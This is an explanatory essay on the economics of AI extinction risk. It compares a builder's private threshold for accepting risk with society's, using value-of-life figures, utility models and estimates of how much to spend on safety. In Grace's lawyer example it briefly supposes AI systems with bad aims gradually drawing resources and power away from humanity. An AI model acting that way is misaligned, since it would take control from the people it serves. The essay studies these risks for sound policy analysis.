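# Private incentives to risk human extinction: why building dangerous AI can pay for the builder and not for humanity

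## The argument and the ideas it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Some existential risks are natural, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Others come from technologies that people choose to build, usually because they stand to gain if the technology works. Economists would ask how much risk a self-interested builder will accept, and how that compares with the amount that would make sense for everyone.

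In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh defines extinction as the complete loss of the species, with no survivors and no recovery. Recessions, wars and pandemics can do immense damage, but people rebuild after them.

A short version of the argument about builders comes from a 2015 online forum discussion of an essay on AI safety. Participants were discussing arms races, in which developers skimp on safety to reach the market or publish before their competitors. A sceptic argued that this could not be a tragedy of the commons, in which herders who share a pasture each gain by adding animals until overgrazing ruins it for all of them. Nobody wants extinction, the sceptic wrote, and nobody is better off if their own AI project causes it than if somebody else's does.

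The reply was that selfish people will take much bigger extinction risks than society should want, as long as they benefit personally. A purely selfish person might consider extinction only as bad as their own death, a loss of roughly $10 million. For society, the loss is at least quadrillions of dollars, and far more if unborn people count.

A later version of the argument in the exchange concerns timing. Suppose the benefit of launching a powerful AI grows every year while the danger falls. At some date the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, and somebody launches. A builder who bears only a small fraction of the true cost reaches that date well before society does. Such a builder need not be reckless in the ordinary sense, because they do wait for the danger to fall, but they still launch too early.

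### One death and eight billion

The decision to build dangerous AI creates externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than the one who decides. If a project ends in extinction, its private cost is what the decision-maker loses, and its social cost is the total loss to everyone affected. If the project goes well, the private gain is the builder's profit, fame or power, while the social gain also includes the benefits to everyone else, which can be large and count in favor of building.

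The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their own risk of death, scaled up to one death. It is not the price at which someone would sell their life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) illustrates the idea with an imaginary survey of 100,000 people. Each person says how much they would pay to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, which would mean one fewer expected death in the group. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total, and that is the value of one statistical life. US agencies use such figures to judge whether a safety rule is worth what it costs.

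Ten million dollars was a reasonable round figure for the value of a statistical life in 2015. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value for that year at $9.6 million and the current value, for analyses with a base year of 2025, at $14.2 million. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the US health department's figure as $14.1 million.

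The estimate of a loss in the quadrillions of dollars also holds up. Eight billion people at $14.2 million each come to about $114 quadrillion. That is surely too high, because it applies American willingness to pay to people who are mostly much poorer, but even a tenth of the American figure gives a total above $11 quadrillion, without counting future people. The share of the loss that the builder counts matters more than the dollar total. If everyone values their own life about equally, a builder who counts only their own death counts one eight-billionth of the loss.

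Real builders would also lose their children and friends. This increases their private loss, but not by enough to matter to the comparison. A builder who values fifty other people as highly as themselves still leaves out more than 99.999999% of people now alive.

The $10 million figure is less reliable for large risks. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, describes the value of a statistical life as a person's willingness to pay for a *small* reduction in their risk of dying, and the EPA warns that it does not measure what people would pay to prevent a certain death. The official figure implies that a person would accept a one-in-100,000 risk of death for $142. Scaled up in proportion, it also implies that they would accept a 50% chance of death for $7.1 million, but nothing in the EPA's survey supports that. So the figure is a reasonable guide to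 how a selfish builder treats a tiny extinction probability p (the chance that a given project kills everyone), but a poor one when p is large.

The acceptance threshold of a person, an organisation or a society is the highest p at which it would still go ahead. The forum claim is that a selfish builder's acceptance threshold is far above society's.

The size of the gap depends partly on whether future people count. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh sets out two positions from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the total view, what matters is the sum of wellbeing, so extinction also destroys the value of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only for people who exist, so extinction is terrible because it kills those now alive, but people who never come into being lose nothing. Leigh leans towards the total view,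 and points out that the unborn cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. The 2015 argument works on either view, because a gap of eight billion to one is already wide enough without counting future people.

### Builders who care about humanity

The builder in the forum argument is purely selfish, but most people are not. Katja Grace dropped the assumption of pure selfishness in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), which she wrote for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. She considers people with ordinary values, who strongly dislike the idea of extinction but may contribute to it anyway. Such people would benefit materially from using a dangerous AI system, and they value humanity's survival, but not radically more than everything else in their lives. The catastrophe is either only a possibility or a long way off, so it doesn't cancel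 the benefit.

In one of Grace's two examples, somebody needs legal help and can pay $10,000 for a human lawyer or $100 for an AI lawyer. The client believes that such AI systems have bad aims, and that humanity is gradually losing power as resources move to them. The client minds this, but one purchase adds very little to the problem, and $9,900 is a lot to pay to avoid so small an effect.

Her other example is a developer who can deploy the largest model to date or try to call the project off. The developer believes that models become an existential threat at some unknown scale, and sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career. Grace stipulates that the developer values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as that career. A 1% risk to humanity's future therefore matters less to the developer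 than losing a tenth of the career, so the developer deploys if stopping would do more damage than that. The developer would give up a whole career to avoid the 1% risk only if they valued humanity's future at more than a hundred careers.

The client is like a driver who adds a little exhaust to a city's air, where the harm comes from millions of similar choices, whereas the developer could kill everyone with a single decision. In both cases, a decent person with moderately strong feelings about humanity knowingly does the dangerous thing.

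Grace also expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would arrive decades after the decisions that led to it. If she is right, the forum argument overstated how much the builder personally stands to lose. It assumed that the builder would at least lose their own life in the catastrophe, but a developer who is sixty when making those decisions might die of other causes first.

This argument relies on hypothetical cases. Grace argues that such situations would be common if advanced AI is dangerous, but she has no measurements of how often they occur. Her evidence that people care much less about strangers than about themselves is the everyday observation that few give away much of what they own, even though the money would do more good for someone poorer. She adds that people have even less reason to hold back if they expect rivals to take the risk anyway.

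### Pasture or lighthouse

The forum sceptic denied that this was a tragedy of the commons, and even people who accept the argument can dispute the label. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can stop others from using it. A common resource, such as an open pasture, is rival but not excludable, so people overuse it. A public good, such as a lighthouse's light, is neither, so people wait for someone else to pay for it.

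In a 2002 article, quoted by a contributor to the online discussion *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called reductions in existential risk global public goods and inferred that the market may undersupply them. He also thought that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. Leigh agrees that reducing the risk is a public good, and writes that the marginal social benefit of effort to reduce it, M, exceeds the marginal private benefit, or MSB(M) > MPB(M). If one country pays to make extinction less likely, every country is safer, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

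The discussion that quotes Bostrom opens with a post in favour of the word "commons". One critic replied that the word suggests the wrong remedy. The usual remedy for an overgrazed pasture is to give it an owner or curator, who limits entry or charges for it. The charge shows who values the grass most, and the money maintains the pasture. None of this works for lighthouses. Ships use the light without paying, some without knowing it, so no price shows how much safety people want. Townspeople and ship owners did pay for some lighthouses, but voluntary gifts set only a lower bound on what people would pay for safety and don't show how many lighthouses there should be.

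The defence was that the critic had picked the wrong resource, and that the one people use up is risky behaviour. If society will tolerate only so much danger in total, one developer's risky project leaves less room for another's, which makes risky behaviour rival.

This is ingenious, but it relies on somebody having set a limit. A pasture can run out of grass even if nobody sets one. Suppose two developers each run a project with a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the risks are independent. The combined risk is 1.99%, so the second project adds slightly less danger than it would alone. The shared danger makes neither project noticeably less attractive to its developer. Rivalry appears only when a government or treaty caps the total risk and enforces the cap. Without a cap, "commons" describes a rule that people might adopt more than their current situation.

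Another contributor saw a difference in the payoffs. A herder who holds back while others overgraze ends up worse off, whereas someone who single-handedly averts extinction ends up far better off. That is true if the effort succeeds, but people have to choose before they know whether it will. The reply was that the best level of effort for one person is lower than the best level for society, which seems right whichever label is used.

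Leigh's lecture treats the probability of extinction as the outcome of two stocks: dangerous capability, which raises it, and defensive capacity, which lowers it. The distinction helps here, though Leigh does not apply it to this dispute. Paying for defences, such as disease surveillance or research on keeping AI systems under control, is a public goods problem, like paying for a lighthouse. The builder in the 2015 argument is adding to dangerous capability, which is a negative externality, so pollution is a closer comparison than a shared pasture or a lighthouse.

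### Five conditions for a structural tragedy

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, puts the kind of good aside and looks at the choices that the actors face. He calls a situation a structural tragedy if it meets five conditions:

1. Two or more actors decide independently, and none of them can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint ("cooperate", C) and seeking an advantage ("defect", D), and one actor's defection harms the others.
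3. Defection pays each actor better than restraint whatever the others do. In symbols, $U_i(D, s_{-i}) > U_i(C, s_{-i})$ for every $s_{-i}$, where $U_i$ is the payoff to actor *i* and $s_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's choices.
4. Every actor would prefer universal restraint to universal defection.
5. Structural barriers prevent enforcement. There may be no authority with the power to compel, no way to verify or affordably monitor what others do, or no way for actors to bind themselves.

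Dasdan proves that under these conditions universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The proof is short because, by condition 3, anyone who is cooperating gains by switching to defection. The definitions already contain much of the result, and the conditions are more useful as a checklist, because removing any one of them prevents the tragedy. In Dasdan's account, deposit insurance removed one of the conditions for bank runs, since insured depositors no longer gain by rushing to withdraw.

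He finds that commons and public goods both meet all five conditions, as do climate change, antibiotic resistance and the governance of AI. By his account, then, it matters little whether the problem is treated as a commons or a public good. However, he applies the conditions too loosely in some cases. He includes bank runs, but the depositors he describes gain by withdrawing if others might withdraw, which is a weaker condition than gaining whatever others do.

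Extinction also fits these conditions awkwardly. The forum sceptic denied something close to condition 3, since a builder who would die with everyone else may do better to hold back, at least while others do. Whether the condition holds depends on p and on how much the builder stands to gain. Condition 4 can also fail, if every builder expects to gain so much that they all prefer a world in which everybody builds. Condition 1 requires at least two actors, whereas the 2015 argument needs only one. A developer with no rivals could still accept far too much risk, because most of the people who would bear it have no part in the decision.

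The sceptic replied that a single selfish individual is unlikely to create a competitive AI project. The sceptic added that for a medium-sized or large organisation of people who care at least about their own and their families' lives, the harm from extinction would outweigh any benefit they could hope for.

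## When the private and the social calculation differ

The sceptic compared the harm from extinction with the benefits that an organisation's members could hope for, but ignored how likely extinction is. Someone who values their own life at $10 million and sees a 1% chance of extinction faces an expected loss of $100,000. People can easily hope to gain more than that from a successful AI project.

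Let *b* be the private gain if the project goes well and *c* the private cost if everyone dies. At extinction probability *p*, the expected gain is (1 − *p*)*b* and the expected loss is *pc*. The gain is larger as long as

$$p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

The right-hand side is the person's acceptance threshold. Society's threshold is *B*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the social gain and *C* is the social cost. Both formulas assume that nothing changes if the project doesn't go ahead.

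The builder's threshold is higher than society's only if *b*/*c* > *B*/*C*. This is equivalent to *b*/*B* > *c*/*C*, which means that the builder's share of the gain is larger than the builder's share of the loss. A small private cost is therefore not enough. The forum argument was mainly about the cost, where a selfish builder counts one life out of eight billion. But if the builder also received only one eight-billionth of the gain, the two shares would be equal, and the builder would accept exactly the risk that society should.

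Valuing 8.2 billion lives at a round $10 million each makes *C* $82 quadrillion, without counting future people. Suppose a successful project is worth $1 quadrillion in total and the builder gains $10 million from it.

| Who decides | Gain if it goes well | Loss if everyone dies | Acceptance threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The builder | $10 million | $10 million | 50% |
| Society | $1 quadrillion | $82 quadrillion | 1.2% |
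| A person with an equal share of the gain | $122,000 | $10 million | 1.2% |
| A person with a smaller share | $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Society, if everyone gained $10 million | $82 quadrillion | $82 quadrillion | 50% |

The builder and society disagree because the builder gains 82 times as much as the average person. If everyone gained $10 million, society would also accept a 50% risk. Someone who stood to gain only $50,000 would be more cautious than society, refusing a 1% risk that society, on these numbers, should take.

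These dollar values are reliable only for small risks, so the 50% isn't a prediction of how a builder would behave. The arithmetic is more reliable near society's threshold. At a risk of 2%, which society should refuse, anyone who expects to gain more than about $204,000, far less than a founder's fortune, does better by going ahead. The condition itself doesn't depend on dollars, since *b*, *c*, *B* and *C* can stand for any measure of how much gains and losses matter to people.

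An online post, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, similarly finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. The post adds that spreading AI safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of killing everyone and its builder will accept at most 50%. The builder refuses, so the project endangers nobody. If a new technique cuts the danger to 40%, the builder goes ahead and exposes everyone to that risk.

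### Why population size can cancel out

In the best-known economic model of the problem, a decision-maker responsible for eight billion people need not be far more careful than one responsible only for themselves.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses. The planner chooses how long to run a powerful AI, *T*. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate *g*, but there is also a constant risk δ per period that it kills everyone. Humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, and the planner's expected welfare is

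$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u(c_0e^{gT})$$

Here *N* is the number of people, $c_0$ is each person's initial consumption, and *u* is the wellbeing one person gets from a year's consumption. The planner counts future people but gives them less weight the later they live, and the discount rate ρ sets how quickly that weight falls.

*N* multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't affect which *T* is best. Doubling the population doubles both the harm from extinction and the benefit from success. The planner should keep the AI running until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals *g*/δ. Jones puts that value at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year. The value rises as people get richer, so the planner eventually stops.

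A selfish person with average consumption would choose the same *T* as the planner. This follows from the condition above, because if every person gains *b* and stands to lose *c*, then *B* = *Nb* and *C* = *Nc*, so *B*/*C* = *b*/*c*. The planner may accept anything from no risk to a one-in-three chance of extinction, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value but not on the size of the population.

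The forum argument therefore depends on unequal gains, which Jones's model leaves out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a version with just two competitors, where the winner takes the whole prize but a disaster ruins both. The leader deploys too early because it ignores its rival's ruin, which the planner counts along with the leader's own.

### Who gets the gains

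A real AI project would not share its gains as equally as Jones assumes, but its builders would not take everything either. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually defends free markets, describes trillions of dollars in potential profit and enormous benefits for consumers. The economist still expects markets to lead towards disaster, because the danger is an externality.

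In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh argues that firms and states capture much of the upside of a frontier technology but bear only a fraction of the downside. He says markets reward improvements in the average outcome, which innovators can turn into revenue, but price unlikely disasters poorly.

Builders don't need a large fraction of the total to pass the test. Suppose AI companies keep only 1% of the $1 quadrillion in the example, and the public receives the other 99% through cheaper goods and better services. The companies still have $10 trillion. If 100,000 owners and employees divide it equally, each receives $100 million, more than 800 times the average person's share. Builders can therefore have a strong reason to take excessive risks even when the public gets most of the benefit.

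Gains that everyone shares raise both thresholds. A cure for cancer, for example, would help a builder about as much as anyone else. Suppose that everyone, including the builder, would each get $5 million worth of better health and cheaper goods, and that the builder would also make $10 million in profit. Society's threshold would then be 33% and the builder's 60%. The builder would still accept too much risk, but the difference is much smaller than between 50% and 1.2%.

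Power and prestige, by contrast, add to *b* because people want them, but they add little to *B*, because one person's power is largely power over others and only one team can be first. Leigh worries that a company or government with AI far beyond human ability could gain an advantage that ordinary competition and politics could no longer correct. That advantage may be the largest part of what its expected holder stands to gain, but it leaves everyone else worse off even if the AI works perfectly.

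The gap between the private and social calculations should be widest where builders want profit, status or control, and narrowest where they mainly want medical advances. A developer who wants AI to cure a disease in their own family would gain a lot from the cure, but so would millions of other families.

### Counting future people

Counting future people raises the social cost of extinction, but it may also raise the gain from success, so it doesn't necessarily lower society's threshold. Suppose that ten more generations of 8.2 billion people matter as much as the present one. The social cost rises from $82 quadrillion to $902 quadrillion. If the gain stays at $1 quadrillion, society's threshold falls from 1.2% to about 0.11%. If each later generation also gains $1 quadrillion, the threshold stays at 1.2% because the gain and the cost grow in proportion, which is also why *N* dropped out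 of Jones's model.

Which case is realistic depends on what happens if the builder holds back. If humanity would get the same technology more safely a few decades later, people due to be born in 200 years would lose almost nothing from the delay, but they would never be born if the hasty version caused extinction, so they have a strong interest in caution. If turning down the project means never having the technology, they too have a stake in going ahead.

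Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a future in which consumption grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the economy and growth jumps to 30%. The second future comes with a chance that everyone dies immediately. In their preferred case, a planner who counts future people but discounts the future at 3% a year would accept an extinction probability of at most 0.28%.

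That number is less solid than it looks. In their preferred case risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer, is 1.5. Wellbeing then has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift. Their threshold works out as

$$p^* = 1-\frac{W_0}{W_A}, \qquad W \propto 1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{C_0}}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\rho+g/2}$$

where $W_0$ is welfare without the AI and $W_A$ welfare if the AI turns out well, each with its own growth rate *g*. $C_0$ is today's consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level, at which life has no value in the model. Solving backwards from 0.28% gives a $C_0$ of about 47,000, which looks like consumption in dollars, as if people could subsist on a dollar a year. At that level people are already so close to the ceiling that AI can hardly improve their lives. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption,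 compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's value in the same formula ($C_0$ = 16) raises the threshold to about 16%.

Growiec and Prettner's results are more useful for showing how concern for the future affects the tolerable risk. With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% then raises the tolerable risk from 45% to 88%, because a patient planner cares more about the benefits of endless fast growth. With γ = 1.5, the same cut lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the upper limit on wellbeing anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner, and a patient planner won't risk much for that.

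Choosing a discount rate is partly an ethical decision. Leigh points out that at 5% a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now, a conclusion few people would accept.

If AI lengthens lives, concern for future people can make a planner accept more risk, because they would live longer too. Jones gives an example in which the same number of people are born each year and all of them, present or future, count equally. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan, it doubles total welfare, so a planner should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to get it. The example assumes that the planner must take the gamble now or give up the longer lives forever. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk.

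For people alive today, forty extra years of life at $250,000 a year are worth $10 million, the gain that raised society's threshold to 50% in the table. Bostrom (2026) defends a position of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only existing people and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. His models allow for progress in safety and the diminishing value of extra years of life, and they suggest that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

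Eight billion present lives are enough to make the forum argument work if the public mostly gets cheaper goods while the builders get rich. They may not be enough if AI would give everyone alive decades of extra life. A selfish builder and a planner who ignores future people might then both accept a large risk, and the case for stopping them would depend mainly on people who haven't been born. Justifying that risk would still require existing people to prefer gambling now to waiting for a safer system, and the old and sick would have much less time to wait than the young.

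Adding up individual losses may also understate how bad extinction is. To each person, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as dangerous as the certain death of a random tenth of the population, and Jones's planner treats the two as equally bad. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this view, which is that a population can recover from individual deaths by having more children, but not if everyone dies together.

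### What people alive today would pay for safety

If somebody will build AI anyway, the remaining choice is how much to spend on making it safer. The case for spending more depends much less on future people than the case against building does.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares the risk from advanced AI with Covid-19. The pandemic carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by cutting back their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

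How much of that is worth spending depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model the share of income that goes to safety, *s*, satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta\times\delta\times\tilde V$$

where η is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and $\tilde V$ is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so safety deserves a little under 2% of income.

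Jones then ran the full model 10 million times with different assumptions. He varied the extinction risk over the next 5 to 20 years from zero to 2%, as well as the value of life, the share of the risk that spending could remove, and how effectively it did so. When he ignored future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raised the average to 18.4%.

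One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. That estimate is old, but spending would have had to grow more than 5,000-fold since then to reach $280 billion.

Jones describes his calculation as selfish, but he is asking what a typical person would want *everyone* to spend on safety. Self-interest alone may not produce that much spending, because the risk in his model depends on the total, which makes safety a public good. A perfectly selfish American could vote for a safety tax and never donate a cent. Jones concludes that the actions of AI labs involve "huge externalities" and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

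Growiec and Prettner get much higher numbers. With γ = 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The problem with their 0.28% has little effect on this result, since using Jones's value of a year of life only lowers it to about 80%. But the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because they assume 30% growth, which increases consumption eightfold in about seven years. Giving up seven-eighths of consumption is then like always being seven years behind, which doesn't seem an outrageous sacrifice to avoid a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. If growth were slower, giving up the same percentage would be a much greater sacrifice.

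Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, avoid assumptions about explosive growth and use the methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, including at most $10 billion for AI safety. They estimate that the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would not necessarily cause human extinction.

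A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of up to nine billion, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if benefits to foreigners and future people are ignored.

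The weakest assumption is that the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement. On these cautious assumptions, the package needs to cut the risk by about 0.06 points to break even, or 0.08 if only living Americans count. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

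Shulman and Thornley have a political reason for leaving out future generations. If preventing people from ever existing is an overwhelming moral loss, governments should demand extreme sacrifices from the present population to reduce existential risk even slightly. Voters would reject such a policy, which Shulman and Thornley call overshooting. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would provide most of the same protection with public support.

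Even a government that followed Shulman and Thornley's advice would spend too little on preventing catastrophe if it counted only its own citizens. They imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On cautious figures, it is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not fund it alone, but a group of countries should fund it together. Americans are about one in twenty-five of the people alive, so a government that protects only them ignores most of the people at risk, though it overlooks far less than a selfish builder does.

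## How large a risk of death a self-interested person would accept

Few people would take a 50% chance of death for $10 million, although the selfish builder in the earlier example would. That example treats every extra dollar as equally valuable, but people spend money first on what they want most, so a second million dollars improves their lives less than the first. The compensation they need to accept a risk of death therefore grows faster than the risk.

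This hardly matters for the tiny risks behind the value of a statistical life, but for large risks economists need a utility function, which describes how much wellbeing *u* a person gets from each level of yearly consumption *c*. If death counts as zero, a selfish person accepts an extinction probability *p* as long as

$$(1-p)\times u(\text{if the project succeeds}) > u(\text{without the project})$$

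A 10% risk of death is worth taking only if success would make the rest of the person's life at least 11% better, and a 50% risk only if success would make it at least twice as good.

Jones uses a utility function that is common in economics:

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here γ is risk aversion, and the constant $\bar u$ sets how good life is compared with death. If γ = 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*. Jones sets *c* = 1 at today's average American consumption, about $40,000 a year, and chooses $\bar u$ so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. With γ = 2, the function is then 7 − 1/*c*, so the average American gets 6 units of wellbeing a year, and infinite consumption would raise that only to 7.

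The compensation such a person would want for a risk of death follows from the function, though Jones doesn't work it out. The middle column below scales up the value of a small risk in proportion to the size of the risk, and the last column uses the function with γ = 2.

| Risk of death | Extra yearly consumption, scaled in proportion | Extra yearly consumption, γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $240 | $242 |
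| 1% | $2,400 | $2,580 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $18,500 |
| 10% | $24,000 | $80,000 |
| 14% | $33,600 | $1.7 million |
| 15% | $36,000 | No amount is enough |

The two methods agree about small risks, which is why government agencies can use a single figure for road safety and pollution. The person would accept a 10% risk of death only if they could triple their spending for life. Above one in seven (14.3%), no amount of money would compensate them.

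### One chance in three, or none

In Jones's model, the best time to switch off the AI depends heavily on γ, as much for a selfish person with average consumption as for a social planner. Jones assumes that while the AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. It is then worth running the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption, its value today, to ten.

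With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises very slowly as people get richer. It reaches ten years of consumption only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. By the end of those 40 years, the total risk of extinction is about one in three.

With γ = 2, a year of life becomes worth ten years of consumption once consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, a year of life reaches that value in 2.4 years, and the total risk is 2%.

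If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, nobody should run the AI, even with logarithmic utility. The AI would be worth running only while a year of life was worth less than five years of consumption, and a year of life is already worth six. Doubling the annual risk therefore cuts the total risk worth taking from 33% to zero. Jones says the two annual risk figures are "completely made up", so neither the 33% nor the zero is a forecast. But they show that a person's willingness to gamble does little to predict what they will do until they have an estimate of the danger.

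Jones also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain death is then worth taking. He finds this result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1.

### Money should make the rich cautious

A rich person has less to gain from more money and just as much life to lose. Jones makes this point in general terms, and his function shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a successful project would give its builder unlimited wealth. The most that a selfish builder should accept is

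$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)\,v}$$

where *v* is the value of a year of the builder's life, measured in years of their own consumption.

For a person with average American consumption and γ = 2, *v* is 6 and the acceptance threshold is 1/7, or about 14%. A founder who already spends 100 times as much, $4 million a year, has 6.99 of the 7 possible units of wellbeing. Unlimited wealth would add only 0.01, so the founder should accept a risk of death of at most 0.14%.

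| Risk aversion | Average consumption | 10 times the average | 100 times the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 1.5 | 25% | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| γ = 2 | 14% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| γ = 3 | 7.7% | 0.08% | 0.0008% |

These thresholds assume that consumption would stay the same without AI. In a fuller version of his model, Jones assumes it would grow by 2% a year, which lowers the 14% threshold to 7.1%, because someone who will get richer anyway gains less from the gamble.

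The exact figures for the founder are unreliable. With γ = 2, the function implies that a person who spends $4 million a year would value a year of life at $2.8 billion and pay about $1.1 million to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death. Many rich people climb mountains and fly in helicopters, so they can't all value their safety that highly. The function also fails for the poor. It implies that life is worthless to anyone who spends less than about $5,700 a year, but billions of people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living.

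A value of γ closer to 1 would avoid some of these absurdities and would also make the founder willing to accept a larger risk. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), a founder at 100 times average consumption would accept a 30% risk of death to become another 100 times richer. A person with average consumption would accept a 43% risk for the same 100-fold increase. Wealth still makes people more cautious, but much less than it does when γ is higher.

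My reading of the numbers would be too generous to the forum argument if it relied on logarithmic utility alone.

 At γ = 1.5 or above, money alone gives a founder that rich little reason to accept a risk of more than about 2.5%.

If rich founders knowingly accept more than that, they probably want something other than consumption. To justify a 5% risk, success would have to make the rest of a founder's life about 5% better. Having built the first superintelligence might do that, as might power over what happens next, and neither benefit has an obvious limit like the one on the benefit from consumption. Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the personal reasons for wanting AI sooner. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that glory and ambition motivate Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, more than commercial incentives do. This is a guess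 about one person, but it is consistent with the calculation.

### What longer life is worth

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens life, which appeals to the rich as much as to anyone else. In the fuller version of Jones's model, the extinction risk comes all at once, when people switch the AI on. With γ = 2, a planner should accept at most a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year. If the AI also halves the mortality rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, that limit rises to 29%. With γ = 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

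Most of the increase comes from the extra years of life. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of mortality, so the value of later years shrinks by 2% a year without the AI and by 1.5% with it. The slower decline makes a life worth a third more, which is enough to justify a 25% risk even if nobody gets richer. By comparison, replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption raises the threshold only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

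The founder who would accept only a 0.14% risk of death for unlimited wealth would accept the same 25% risk for a longer life. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", so longer life, unlike consumption, doesn't lose its appeal as people get richer.

Bostrom considers much longer lives. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person now alive another 40 years. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch raises life expectancy as long as

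$$(1-p)\times 1400 > 40$$

which means any *p* below about 97%. The 1,400 years matter a lot to this result. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Discounting at 3% a year makes the longer life worth 1.8 times as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk falls to 44%.

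People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a life rises as its length to the power of 0.74. On its own, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. Combined with 3% discounting, it lowers the risk to 35%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the acceptable risk rises to 61%.

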